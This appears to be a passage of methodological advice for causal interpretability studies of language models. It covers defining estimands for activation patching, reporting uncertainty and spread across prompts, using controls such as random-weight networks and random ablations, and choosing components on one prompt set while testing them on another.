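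Researchers should first state the estimand, the exact quantity they are estimating, by specifying both prompts, the outcome, the replacement value and the baseline. For example, Méloux and colleagues insert corrupted values into a clean run and call the change a natural indirect effect (NIE), which fits Pearl's definition only if the clean prompt is the baseline. Patching in both directions also gives the total indirect effect (TIE).

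Averages should be reported with their uncertainty and, separately, the spread across prompts, preferably for each template. Vaidyanathan and colleagues did both when they removed every head in GPT-2 small. They reported a 95% interval for the average drop and the number of prompt pairs that followed the same pattern. For circuits, Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest an average overlap of at least 0.8 across 100 or more bootstrap samples, though none of the averages in their own table reaches 0.8.

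Controls help show whether a method produces false findings. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from an experiment in which a standard brain-scan analysis detected social emotions in a dead fish. The paper warns that even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, so one useful control is to repeat the analysis on such a network. Another is to remove an equal number of randomly chosen components of the same types, as Li and Subramani did.

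Researchers should choose components on one set of prompts and measure their effects on another, because components at the top of a noisy ranking may be there partly by chance. For example, *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) used 128 questions from one benchmark to choose where to patch, then tested those fixed choices on 512 questions from another. The study patched in both directions, compared the results with random changes of the same size, and accepted an effect only if, in both directions, it had the same sign as in the first set and a 95% interval that excluded zero.
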